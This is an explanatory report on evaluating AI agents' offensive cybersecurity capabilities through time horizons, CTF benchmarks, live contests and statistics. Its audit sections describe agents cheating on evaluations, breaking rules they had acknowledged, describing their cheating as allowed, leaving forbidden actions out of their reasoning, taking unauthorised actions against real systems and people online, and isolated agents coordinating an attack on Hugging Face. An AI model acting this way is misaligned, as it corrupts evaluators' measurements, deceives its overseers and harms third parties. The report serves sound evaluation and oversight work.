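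METR has more measured times, but it also relies on experts' judgement. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's 228 software tasks use an expert's estimate because METR could not get a valid measurement. For each of the others, METR typically timed about four attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful ones.

Even accurate human times may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. The standard fit assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line.

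The evidence for the flat stretch comes from software tasks, and hacking tasks may not have the same one. If they do, the cyber time horizon would have grown unusually fast while models were in that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes falls within it, so part of the fast growth in AISI's trend might reflect the tasks themselves.

### Other cyber time horizons

Two other studies used METR's method on hacking tasks. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) combined five benchmarks whose tasks ranged from half a second to 25 hours. The 2026 study by Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and had help from ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that Lyptus grew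 out of the same line of work.

| Study | Success rate | Limit | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | 50% | One attempt per task | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | 2 million tokens | About 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | – | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

The two studies found similar doubling times, but the best models in Lyptus's study had a horizon about 30 times as long as that of the best models in Peters's study, which came out less than a year earlier. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, a year of progress would lengthen the horizon only about fourfold, so most of the difference must come from the methods.

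The human times are a likely reason the cyber horizons were so much shorter than METR's. Peters based many of them on first solve times, such as Cybench's, which measure the fastest team instead of a typical expert. If a typical expert needs an hour for a challenge that the fastest team solved in ten minutes, a model's solve counts as a ten-minute task. When a reader raised this problem, Peters agreed that it could be a significant reason for the gap. The single attempts may also have contributed, and Peters lists them as a limitation in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025).

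Lyptus and AISI used similar token limits but reported time horizons at different success rates, 50% for Lyptus and 80% for AISI. If the odds of success halve with each doubling of human time, as in the Sonnet example, Lyptus's 3-hour horizon at 50% would be about 45 minutes at 80%. That is close to the 40 minutes that AISI found for one recent model at 2.5 million tokens. The slope is an assumption and the two suites contain different tasks, but the results may agree better than a direct comparison of 3 hours with 40 minutes would imply.

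Lyptus also found that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget went from 2 million to 10 million tokens, The Decoder reports. Like AISI, the Lyptus researchers concluded that they were probably underestimating the rate of progress.

### A fixed limit or the whole curve

For some comparisons, a low fixed limit gives the same answer as a higher one and takes much less computing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, matches open-weight models with earlier closed models that performed about equally well. AISI gave each model five runs of 2.5 million tokens on 70 tasks, a subset it chose to allow comparison with older results. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. When AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and its full suite of 96 tasks,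 the open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

A fixed 2.5-million-token limit is a poor basis for estimating how long a task a model can handle, or how fast that length is growing, because both estimates change a great deal with the limit. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at equal budgets across a wide range. Equal budgets keep the comparison fair, and the range shows whether a newer model's lead grows as the budget rises, which a single score can't show.

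Raising the limit is expensive, especially since an evaluator also has to rerun older models whose original runs stopped at 2.5 million tokens. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs. It is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve harder tasks.

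A full curve would still leave too few long tasks. The best models fail even less often at 50 million tokens, so a useful estimate of their horizons requires more tasks that take experts well over 12 hours, and people willing to be timed on them.

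## Audits of whether captured flags were earned

The flag check can't show how an agent got its flag, so evaluators have to examine the logs. Several groups have done this at scale since late 2025. Their estimates of how often agents cheat on Cybench range from 0.3% to 37%, mostly because they counted different things under different conditions.

### Two ways to pass without the skill

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. Hamin and Edelman define cheating in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. Under this definition, which doesn't depend on the model's intentions, an agent that copies a flag from a website has cheated even if nobody told it not to.

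Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, where the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring.

Solution contamination can affect challenges that are newer than the model, because the agent can find the answer during the run. CAISI distinguishes this from training-data contamination, where the model saw the challenge or its solution in training. Disconnecting the agent from the internet doesn't always prevent solution contamination. In some of CAISI's runs, agents found a Cybench flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

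Grader gaming is difficult in a CTF because the agent must submit the exact flag. Every model in CAISI's analysis tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess worked. CVE-Bench is easier to game because its scorer checks for an effect on a server, such as whether it has become unresponsive. Some agents crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability. CAISI found successful cheating of this kind in at least 4.8% of its CVE-Bench logs. It found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs, all of it solution contamination.

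### Three audits of Cybench

CAISI had far too many logs for people to read, so three language models reviewed each one using a list of known types of cheating and the challenge's intended solution (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). The models rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked the successful cases. On Cybench, they confirmed three instances of cheating by GPT-5 and one by o3.

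Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran a new experiment for the security company Dreadnode. They gave 22 models one run at each of 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. Each run could last up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. They audited every run but excluded Grok 4.20's 23 runs under one set of instructions from the results, because the model mostly stopped without doing anything.

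*Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, an April 2026 audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues, found cheating by four models in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs.

| | CAISI | Stein and colleagues | Kouremetis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Old logs from at least 11 models on 40 challenges | 464 successful runs | 22 models on 23 challenges |
| What counts | A solution found through cheating | A solution found through cheating | Any attempt to cheat in a successful run |
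| Internet access | Through the command line and Python | Available in at least some runs | Dedicated search and page-reading tools |
| Share of | All logs | Successful runs | Successful runs |
| Result | At least 0.3% | 3.4% | 37.1% |

The 37.1% comes from the runs without any instruction about cheating. In those runs, the models captured 210 flags in 506 attempts, a pass rate of 41.5%. Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating in 78 of the 210 successful runs. They count only the other 132 as solved and call the resulting 26.1% the solve rate. All but one of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once.

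### Why the rates differ so much

The denominators explain some of the difference. CAISI divided by all its logs, including failed runs, while Kouremetis and colleagues divided by successful runs only. Their 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of all 506 runs, which is still about 50 times CAISI's figure.

Kouremetis and colleagues count a run as cheated if the agent searched for the challenge or its contest by name, or looked for the flag in its own sandbox (the isolated computer it works on). Even if the agent finds nothing and then solves the challenge properly, the run counts as a cheated pass.

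Many of these attempts probably didn't help. Agents captured the flag in 47% of the runs where they tried to cheat (78 of 167) and in 39% of the runs where they didn't (132 of 339). If cheating had usually revealed the answer, the 47% should have been much closer to 100%. Agents may also be more likely to cheat on challenges they find hard, so the comparison doesn't show how much cheating helped when it worked.

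Dreadnode's agents also had dedicated tools for searching the web and reading pages, while CAISI's had to reach the internet with ordinary commands. Of the 167 Dreadnode runs with attempted cheating, 161 involved a web search. CAISI also tested mostly older models, and the only two that successfully looked up solutions were among the newest.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that instructions against cheating may have kept the rates down in earlier evaluations. That can't explain CAISI's low figure, because its Cybench prompt didn't tell models not to look up flags or walkthroughs, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

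Every audit can miss cases. Dreadnode's first reviewer, a language model, tended to overlook signs of cheating in logs longer than 100 messages, and the average log had about 111. The team therefore added a program that searched for suspicious patterns, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. CAISI describes its figures as lower bounds.

### Telling agents not to cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues tested two instructions. The standard one told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. The severe one added that the evaluators were monitoring the run, listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure.

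| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with attempted cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Successful runs with cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The standard instruction sharply reduced cheating but hardly changed the pass rate. Agents that no longer copied an answer often found it on their own, so the original solve rate of 26.1% understates the models' ability. If their ability was closer to the 34% to 36% they achieved with an instruction, cheating had raised the score by about 5 to 7 points rather than 15.

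What an evaluator does with cheated runs can change a model's score completely. These are the results for two of Dreadnode's models:

| Treatment of cheated runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Count captured flags as solved | 19/23 (83%) | 10/23 (43%) |
| Count them as failures | 8/23 (35%) | 2/23 (9%) |
| Leave them out | 8/8 (100%) | 2/10 (20%) |
| Run again with the standard instruction, counting cheating as failure | 20/23 (87%) | 9/23 (39%) |

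The first three rows use the same runs. Leaving out cheated runs gives Opus a perfect score because it happened to solve all eight challenges on which it didn't try to cheat. Counting cheated runs as failures understates its ability, since Opus solved 20 challenges cleanly when told not to cheat. Rerunning the test gives the most useful estimate, but it costs more.

Each model was run only once per challenge under each instruction. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs through the 23 challenges can differ by about four solves by chance. The increases in clean solves for Opus (from 8 to 20) and GPT-5.4 (from 2 to 9) are larger than that, but many of the differences between models are not.

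Even with the severe instruction against cheating, eight models produced at least one cheated pass. Runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which agents looked for answers in their own sandbox rose from 15 to 20. In seven cases the agent mentioned the rule and then broke it.

The effect on scores can also be larger than in Dreadnode's test. Kouremetis and colleagues report that when Lee, Bae and Yun told their agents not to cheat in *CTFusion*, the pass rate fell by 29% in relative terms. The agents may have depended on cheating, or the instruction may have discouraged legitimate research as well.

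Developers seldom report such audits with their scores. Kouremetis and colleagues found no mention of a cheating audit for cybersecurity results in the system cards and technical reports of the seven developers they studied. Those results include the near-perfect Cybench scores that led Anthropic to call the benchmark saturated.

### Attempted cheating in AISI's tests

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported a similar analysis of the institute's own cyber tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if the agent takes it as a shortcut to the goal and it either breaks the task's rules or falls outside the task's scope. A language model checked each run for such actions. AISI had tested this monitor on known examples of cheating but warns that it may have missed other cases.

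All five models attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart, which range from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). Three of the models also appear in Dreadnode's study:

| Model | Dreadnode, no instruction | Dreadnode, standard | Dreadnode, severe | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
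| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 11.4% |

AISI's rates are closer to Dreadnode's results with an instruction than to those without one, as expected, since AISI's tasks come with rules. The comparison is rough, however, because the tasks and definitions differ and a single challenge changes Dreadnode's rates by 4.3 points. Neither study found that more capable models cheat more often.

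These are attempts to cheat, not flags that AISI wrongly counted as solved. AISI staff review the logs behind its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. The review takes time, which AISI expects to become a bigger problem as developers release models faster.

Asking the model whether it cheated takes much less work but isn't reliable. Models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half of the time, and sometimes presented them as allowed. Their written reasoning was also an unreliable guide. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of its cases.

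### Where 1,056 flags came from

An audit can also start from the flag instead of looking for bad behaviour. In August 2026, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* traced each captured flag back to the point where it first appeared in the log and checked whether the agent had carried out a real attack before it saw the flag. The runs used D-CIPHER with six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, with a limit of $3 per run.

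| How the agent got the flag | Share of 1,056 flags |
|---|---|
| Carried out an attack on the target | 72.9% |
| Worked out the flag by reasoning, as a person confirmed | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

Cheating accounts for little of the 16.2%. The agent recalled the flag from training or looked it up in only 17 of these roughly 171 cases. In 151, it found the flag in the challenge environment without a demonstrated attack. The main problem was therefore the challenges, some of which left their flags too easy to find.

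In the provenance study, neither an attack nor reasoning supported 31.0% of the flags captured on Cybench. This does not confirm Dreadnode's 37.1%, because the two figures measure different things. If an agent searched for a walkthrough, found nothing and then carried out the attack, Dreadnode would include the run in its figure, while the provenance study would count the flag as earned.

Accepting only flags from a demonstrated attack lowered each model's score by 17 to 23 points. The drop varied more by benchmark than by model, from 11 points on CTFTiny to 30 on InterCode-CTF. The order of the models also changed, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings across all four benchmarks together, where 1 means the order stayed the same. With only six models, a small change in one score can change several positions in the ranking.

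This rule is too strict for some challenges, since working out a flag by reasoning can take skill. On one reverse engineering challenge, all six models found the flag without running an attack, and the researchers confirmed that each had derived it properly. On a cryptography challenge, however, all six found the flag already visible.

Two language models judged the logs separately, and security researchers rechecked 92 flags without seeing the verdicts. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a flag was earned and 86.7% of the verdicts that the agent had not demonstrated an attack. The models had no reference solutions, which CAISI had found very helpful for recognising unintended solutions. On very easy challenges, even a person can't always tell a legitimate solution from a shortcut.

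The researchers also tried a simpler method, searching for keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. The search matched 28% of the earned flags and 29% of the unsupported ones, so it was useless for telling them apart. The command `strings`, which prints readable text from a program, may be part of a careful analysis or may reveal an exposed flag at once, so the judge needs to know what came before it.

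Faulty environments can also lead to unearned flags. In both of the paper's detailed examples, the agent couldn't reach something it needed, either a file or the target server. One agent then produced the flag from memory, and the other found it in the organisers' published solution. Counting these runs as solved hides both the broken challenge and the shortcut.

### Testing for remembered flags

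The simplest test for training-data contamination is to ask a model for the flag without giving it the challenge files, much as Palisade did for InterCode-CTF in 2024. *Reveree* (2026) gave models only each challenge's description. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.4% of the picoCTF flags exactly, and its answers shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag for 25.9%. These percentages would match 2 and 7 out of 27 challenges, so the sample may be small. No model reproduced a complete flag from the NYU challenges.

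By contrast, *AICrypto* (2025), a benchmark of cryptography tasks, concludes that contamination has not meaningfully inflated its scores. Of its 150 CTF challenges, 85 have official solutions online, and models tended to do worse on those than on the other 65. But if the challenges with official solutions are harder, a model could benefit from contamination and still score lower on them.

A fairer comparison keeps the challenge the same and changes how it looks. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) did this by rewriting the Python code of 16 challenges, 14 from InterCode-CTF and 2 from Cybench. Some versions had renamed variables and functions, and others had extra code that did nothing useful or misleading comments. The strongest change used a separate program to encrypt text and compress the code. None of the changes affected what the program did, and the original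 solution script still had to work on every version.

Each challenge had 24 versions, including the original. Thirteen configurations of nine models each attempted every version five times, for nearly 25,000 runs in total. Each run was limited to 200,000 tokens and three submissions, and InterCode-CTF runs were also limited to 50 messages.

| Version | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
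| New names | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditions | 95.1% |
| Added functions | 94.3% |
| Added loops | 88.5% |
| All four additions, in smaller amounts | 64.0% |
| All four additions and new names | 55.7% |
| Encrypted and compressed | 28.4% |

Changing the names made almost no difference, which is good evidence that the models weren't just recognising familiar code. The lower scores in the last three rows don't show that they were, because heavily rewritten code is harder for anyone to read. Agents used nearly twice as many tool calls when all four additions were present. Across the experiment, 97.9% of failures came from reaching the token limit and 1.1% from submitting three wrong flags. Some of the failed runs might well have succeeded with the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows.

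The method can't directly detect a remembered flag. Because the rewritten program behaves the same way, its flag should also be the same, so a model that remembers the flag could submit it for any version. The low success rate on the compressed versions suggests that this rarely happened. Three of the 16 challenges only require running a script, which an agent can do without reading the code. If agents solved those three every time, they solved the other 13 in only about 12% of runs on the compressed versions.

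Honarvar and colleagues chose challenges that earlier models could solve reliably. This let them measure a drop from a high starting point. But these challenges are easy, and remembering a published solution may matter more on a hard challenge that the model couldn't otherwise solve.

### Internet access as a setting

Internet access can raise an agent's score as much as a better model can. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* reports that web search raised an agent's score in the CTFusion study from 12.59% to 24.07%, and that several of the agent's flags came from published solutions.

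However, a fully offline test may understate what an agent could do in practice, because it blocks resources that a human attacker could use. CAISI found that agents mostly went online to install software. They also read documentation and, in cryptography challenges, used FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, but lets agents in cyber tests install packages and visit approved websites.

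In July 2026, AISI gave agents open internet access in 122 runs on cyber ranges, to reflect what a capable human attacker could use. In 10 of those runs, an agent took actions on the live internet outside the scope of the test, some of them aimed at real people. AISI's *Incident Report* says AISI teams must now justify giving agents internet access instead of allowing it by default.

Also in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated during an ExploitGym evaluation, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. A report of CTF results should therefore describe how the agents were isolated and what network access they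 had.

Evaluators don't always know which of their runs had internet access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. It later discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and found a fourth case among them.

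## Live competitions: comparing agents with human teams

Evaluators enter agents in live CTFs mainly because the challenges are new, so there are no published solutions for an agent to look up. The scoreboard also shows how people did on the same challenges under the same time limit. Anthropic, which entered Claude in seven security competitions in 2025, adds that a contest of a few days leaves little time to improve the agent on the challenges that determine its score. Palisade had spent several weeks doing this with InterCode-CTF.

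Evaluators usually report the result as a rank or a percentile. Both are easy to understand, but they depend heavily on who else entered and how the contest awards points.

### CTFusion: five live contests and 180 old challenges

Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to run several agents in a contest without disturbing it. The agents share one account through a program that sits between them and the contest server. The program keeps a separate record for each agent and passes on only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the organisers see a single team. Separate accounts would fill the scoreboard with extra teams, and if the agents shared an account without this program, the first to solve a challenge would close it for the others.

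The researchers chose five CTFs from 192 held online between January and August 2025. The five covered a range of categories and ran on CTFd, a common contest platform that programs can connect to. Judging by the published percentages, they had 176 challenges in total. The researchers ran three models, each with both EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each of the six combinations had up to three attempts per challenge, at about $3 each, and one success was enough. The six combinations also attempted 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench with the same settings.

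| Model | Agent | Live contests | NYU challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |

The average was 6.3% in the live contests and 14.4% on the NYU challenges. Lee and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks overestimate what agents can do, and that contamination may be part of the reason. The NYU challenges date from 2017 to 2023, many have public solutions, and all three models have training data from 2024 or later.

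The paper also reports that the three models ranked in the same order on both sets, but this holds only for the average of the two agents. With D-CIPHER, GPT-4.1 led on the NYU set, but Gemini solved 10 live challenges and GPT-4.1 solved 9, and these counts are too low to rank the models reliably.

### How much of the gap is difficulty?

The live challenges may have been harder. To check, the researchers compared the contests' weights on CTFtime, a site that tracks CTFs worldwide. The weights averaged 39.6 for the live contests and 31.6 for the NYU rounds, which the researchers consider broadly comparable. But CTFtime assigns a weight to a whole event, based on participation, past placings and votes, so it is only a rough guide to the difficulty of individual challenges. The live contests' weights also varied widely, from about 24.5 for three of them to 55 for SekaiCTF and 69 for UIUCTF.

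Results from SekaiCTF, which also supplied 12 of Cybench's challenges, show that difficulty mattered. Five of the six combinations did not place there, presumably because they solved nothing. Without SekaiCTF's 37 challenges, about a fifth of the live set, those five combinations solved 7.1% of the live challenges and 13.4% of the NYU set, which makes their NYU score 1.9 times their live score instead of 2.4 times.

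The instruction not to cheat lowered D-CIPHER's NYU score with GPT-4.1 and Gemini from 13.6% to 9.7%. The same two combinations averaged 5.4% in the live contests, so the instruction removed just under half of the gap between the NYU and live scores. Harder challenges in the live contests could account for the rest, or the models may have kept using what they remembered.

Contamination probably raised the NYU scores, but by less than a factor of two. Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive rather than conclusive.

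### Palisade's two AI tracks

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes AI vs. Humans, a contest that Palisade Research and the training company Hack The Box held in March 2025. The contest had 20 challenges, lasted 48 hours and offered AI teams a prize pool of $7,500. The agents worked without human help. To make entry easy, the organisers used only cryptography and reverse engineering challenges that an agent could solve on its own machine.

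Four of the seven agents solved 19 challenges, and the best of them, CAI, came 20th. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold. One person built another of the four, Imperturbable, in 17 hours by adapting EnIGMA and Claude Code. The contest was too easy to show whether the extra development time made a difference. Palisade had set the difficulty so that its own older agent, ReAct&Plan, would solve about half of the challenges, but that agent solved 14.

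A week later, some of the agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger contest with 62 challenges. CAI solved 20 and finished 859th of 8,129 teams. Palisade's Claude Code agent, which had come 21st in the first contest, solved 5 and finished 2,496th. About two-thirds of the challenges required connecting to another machine, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to do.

CAI's final rank of 859th is very weak evidence of how it would have done over the full contest. *CAI* (2025) reports that the agent was in 22nd place after three hours, when its developers switched it off. The contest ran from 21 to 26 March, so hundreds of teams had days to overtake it.

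Hack The Box also recorded how long participants took from first opening a challenge to submitting its flag. This measures effort better than time since the start of the contest, which Cybench had to use for many of its challenges. Petrov and Volkov applied METR's method to these times and estimated a 50% time horizon of about one hour. The estimate was about 78 minutes when they took the top 1% of teams as the experts, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. But only people who found a flag have a finishing time, so hard challenges can look quicker than they would be for a typical entrant. CAI's early stop may also have lowered the estimate, because the agent had no chance to solve more challenges.

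### GPT-5's 25th place

Later in 2025, Palisade entered GPT-5 in three contests with stronger fields. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the model came 25th in the qualifier for ASIS CTF, one of the year's most highly rated events, ahead of 93% of the teams that solved at least one challenge. It finished ahead of about 90% in the other two, CorCTF and snakeCTF.

GPT-5 competed with human involvement. The researchers either pasted challenges into ChatGPT and asked for a solution or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a solution from ChatGPT failed, they showed it the error message. They report times for individual challenges but no total cost. GPT-5 solved 10 challenges across all three contests, so each placing depends on only a few solves.

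GPT-5 Pro solved one ASIS cryptography challenge in 35 minutes, while the median human team took 5 hours 52 minutes and the fastest took 25 minutes. This comparison overstates the model's speed advantage over the median team, because the human times start when the organisers released the challenge and so include any time a team spent asleep or on other challenges.

Reworr and colleagues also emphasise that GPT-5 finished between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the third-ranked team, which finished 24th in the qualifier, may have sent only a few of its players or stopped once it was sure of a place in the final.

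### Results from 2026

By spring 2026, agents had greatly changed the easier contests. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) is a player's account of the contest at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco. Only the winning team came close to solving every challenge in 2025, but 16 teams did in 2026, and the top 10 had fully automated the work. The player used Claude Code on a $100 monthly plan, with a one-line prompt and occasional steering, and solved nearly every challenge but did not reach the top 10.

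Claw Stack's *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* reports that the company's team of agents ran unattended for 24 hours at BearcatCTF, solved 40 of 44 challenges and came 20th of 362 teams.

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran autonomous agents alongside a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. They tested four agents with three Claude models each. The best of the 12 combinations earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, with model costs of $96.32. Its score probably includes some luck because it was the highest of 12. Of the 95 participants in the contest, 41 had joined a study that gave them an AI assistant, so the agents were not being compared with unaided human teams.

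The field was much stronger at the July final of Codegate, a South Korean contest. An agent from the university KAIST competed for 24 hours without human help against 20 teams, most of which had come through a qualifier. It was 18th after one hour and 7th after four, according to a report from the venue (김, 2026, *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*), and it finished 18th (김, 2026, *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*). The organisers also ranked it in the junior division, for individuals under 19, where it came second.

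### Registered teams and active teams

Many teams register for a contest and never solve anything. Counting them makes every other entrant's percentile look better:

| Entry | Place | Ahead of registered teams | Ahead of active teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, PicoCTF | 297th | 97% of 10,460 | 95% of 6,533 |
| GPT-5, ASIS qualifier | 25th | 97% of 715 | 93% of 368 |
| CAI, AI vs. Humans | 20th | 95% of 403 | 87% of 158 |
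| CAI, Cyber Apocalypse | 859th | 89% of 8,129 | 78% of 3,994 |
| EnIGMA with GPT-4.1, UIUCTF | 335th | 66% of 985 | 48% of 642 |

An active team here is one that solved at least one challenge. In the last row, whether the agent beat the typical team depends on which teams are counted. Even among active teams, some will have solved one easy challenge and left, while others worked through the night.

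Human teams now use AI too. In a 2026 Hack The Box contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered agent accounts (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*). Include Security's player, competing alone, finished 5th at BSidesSF in 2025 and estimates they would have finished about 75th in 2026 without AI. An agent that keeps the same rank from one year to the next may therefore have improved a lot.

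In November 2025, Hack The Box separated AI-assisted teams from human-only teams and gave both groups the same 36 challenges. The AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69. The only team to solve all 36 challenges was human-only, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. The large overall advantage therefore came partly from comparing AI-assisted teams with less skilled human players.

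### Points, speed and parallel agents

Most contests break ties by speed. In AI vs. Humans, the four agents that solved 19 challenges ranked from 20th to 33rd. Claude came 30th, partly because an Anthropic researcher started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd, and first among the AI teams, if it had started on time, but Palisade's scoreboard lists other agents in 20th and 21st place.

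Many contests also use dynamic scoring, where a challenge loses value as more teams solve it. At BSidesSF, the hardest challenges were worth up to ten times as much as the easiest. Suppose an agent quickly solves ten easy challenges worth 500 points each, which gives it 5,000 points and possibly the lead. Once most teams have solved those challenges, they might be worth only 100 points each, and the agent's score would fall to 1,000 for the same ten solves.

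Agents often rank high early and then fall, even when scoring isn't the cause. In a contest for technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in 4th place. Over the next two days it solved only two more and finished 39th. Rankings during a contest can also be misleading, because teams may hold back flags they have found. An organiser at Codegate said many teams were doing this on the first day.

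The number of agents also matters. Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at once on different challenges. The winning team at BSidesSF ran several different models in parallel, with another model passing useful discoveries between them. Include Security points out that winning such a tie takes more agents and faster computers, and therefore more money. A rank is hard to interpret without the number of agents and their cost, just as a pass@k score is hard to interpret without k.

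An evaluator also can't repeat the contest to see how much of an agent's placing was luck. In the CTFusion experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with D-CIPHER placed 90th among 375 active teams at CubeCTF, the best result of the six combinations there, but it tied for the lowest solve rate across all five contests.

### What live contests do better

Human results help explain an agent's failures. Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF, a difficult contest in April 2025, and neither did about 70% of the teams that entered. In AI vs. Humans, the one challenge that no AI team solved was also the hardest for people, and only about 14% of human teams solved it. On a static benchmark without human results, an evaluator might suspect that such a challenge was broken.

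Live events also expose weaknesses that an evaluator might not think to test. In a network defence competition, one server displayed an animated text aquarium at every login. The animation filled Claude's context window, and after the scaffold summarised the conversation, the new copy of Claude had lost track of its attempt to log in.

Lee and colleagues recommend giving priority to live contests and using static benchmarks as secondary evidence. That makes sense for checking whether a high score carries over to new challenges. A static set is usually better for comparing two models, because the evaluator can give both the same budget and run each one many times. Tang and colleagues combined some of the advantages of each by running all 12 combinations on the same new challenges during the contest. They found that all four agents did about equally badly with a weaker model, so the choice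 of agent mattered much less. Challenges are new only during the contest, though. The BSidesSF organisers, for example, publish the source code and solutions afterwards.

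## Statistical uncertainty and what published guidance asks evaluators to report

Evaluators can repeat a static benchmark as often as money allows, unlike a live contest. But a benchmark score is only an estimate of a model's ability, and with a few dozen challenges the estimate is rough. Many gaps between models in published CTF results are smaller than the likely error in the scores. Evaluators can calculate that error, and several institutes and research groups have published advice on what else to report.

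### What 40 challenges can resolve

On Cybench's 40 challenges in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 (17.5%) and GPT-4o solved 5 (12.5%). The standard error measures how far such a score typically lies from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar challenges. With one run per challenge, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share solved and n is the number of challenges. For 7 out of 40, this gives √(0.175 × 0.825 / 40), or about 6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so Claude's runs from about 6% to 29%.

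GPT-4o's standard error is about 5.2 points. For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, here 8.0 points. The observed difference is 5 points, well within what chance could produce. At these solve rates, each model would have to be tested on about 390 challenges before a 5-point gap fell outside the 95% margin.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model solves all 40 challenges, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with a true solve rate of 93% would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. The formula also assumes that the challenges are drawn at random. Cybench's challenges came from only four competitions, so a score on a fifth competition could differ by more than the interval suggests.

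### Error from challenges and error from runs

A score can be too high because the benchmark happens to contain challenges that suit the model, or because the model was lucky in its runs. Repeating the runs reduces only the second kind of error. With n challenges and r runs of each,

SE² = (V + W / r) / n

Here V is the variance in the model's chance of success across challenges, and W is the variance between runs on the same challenge, averaged over challenges. More runs per challenge shrink only W / r, while more challenges shrink the whole expression.

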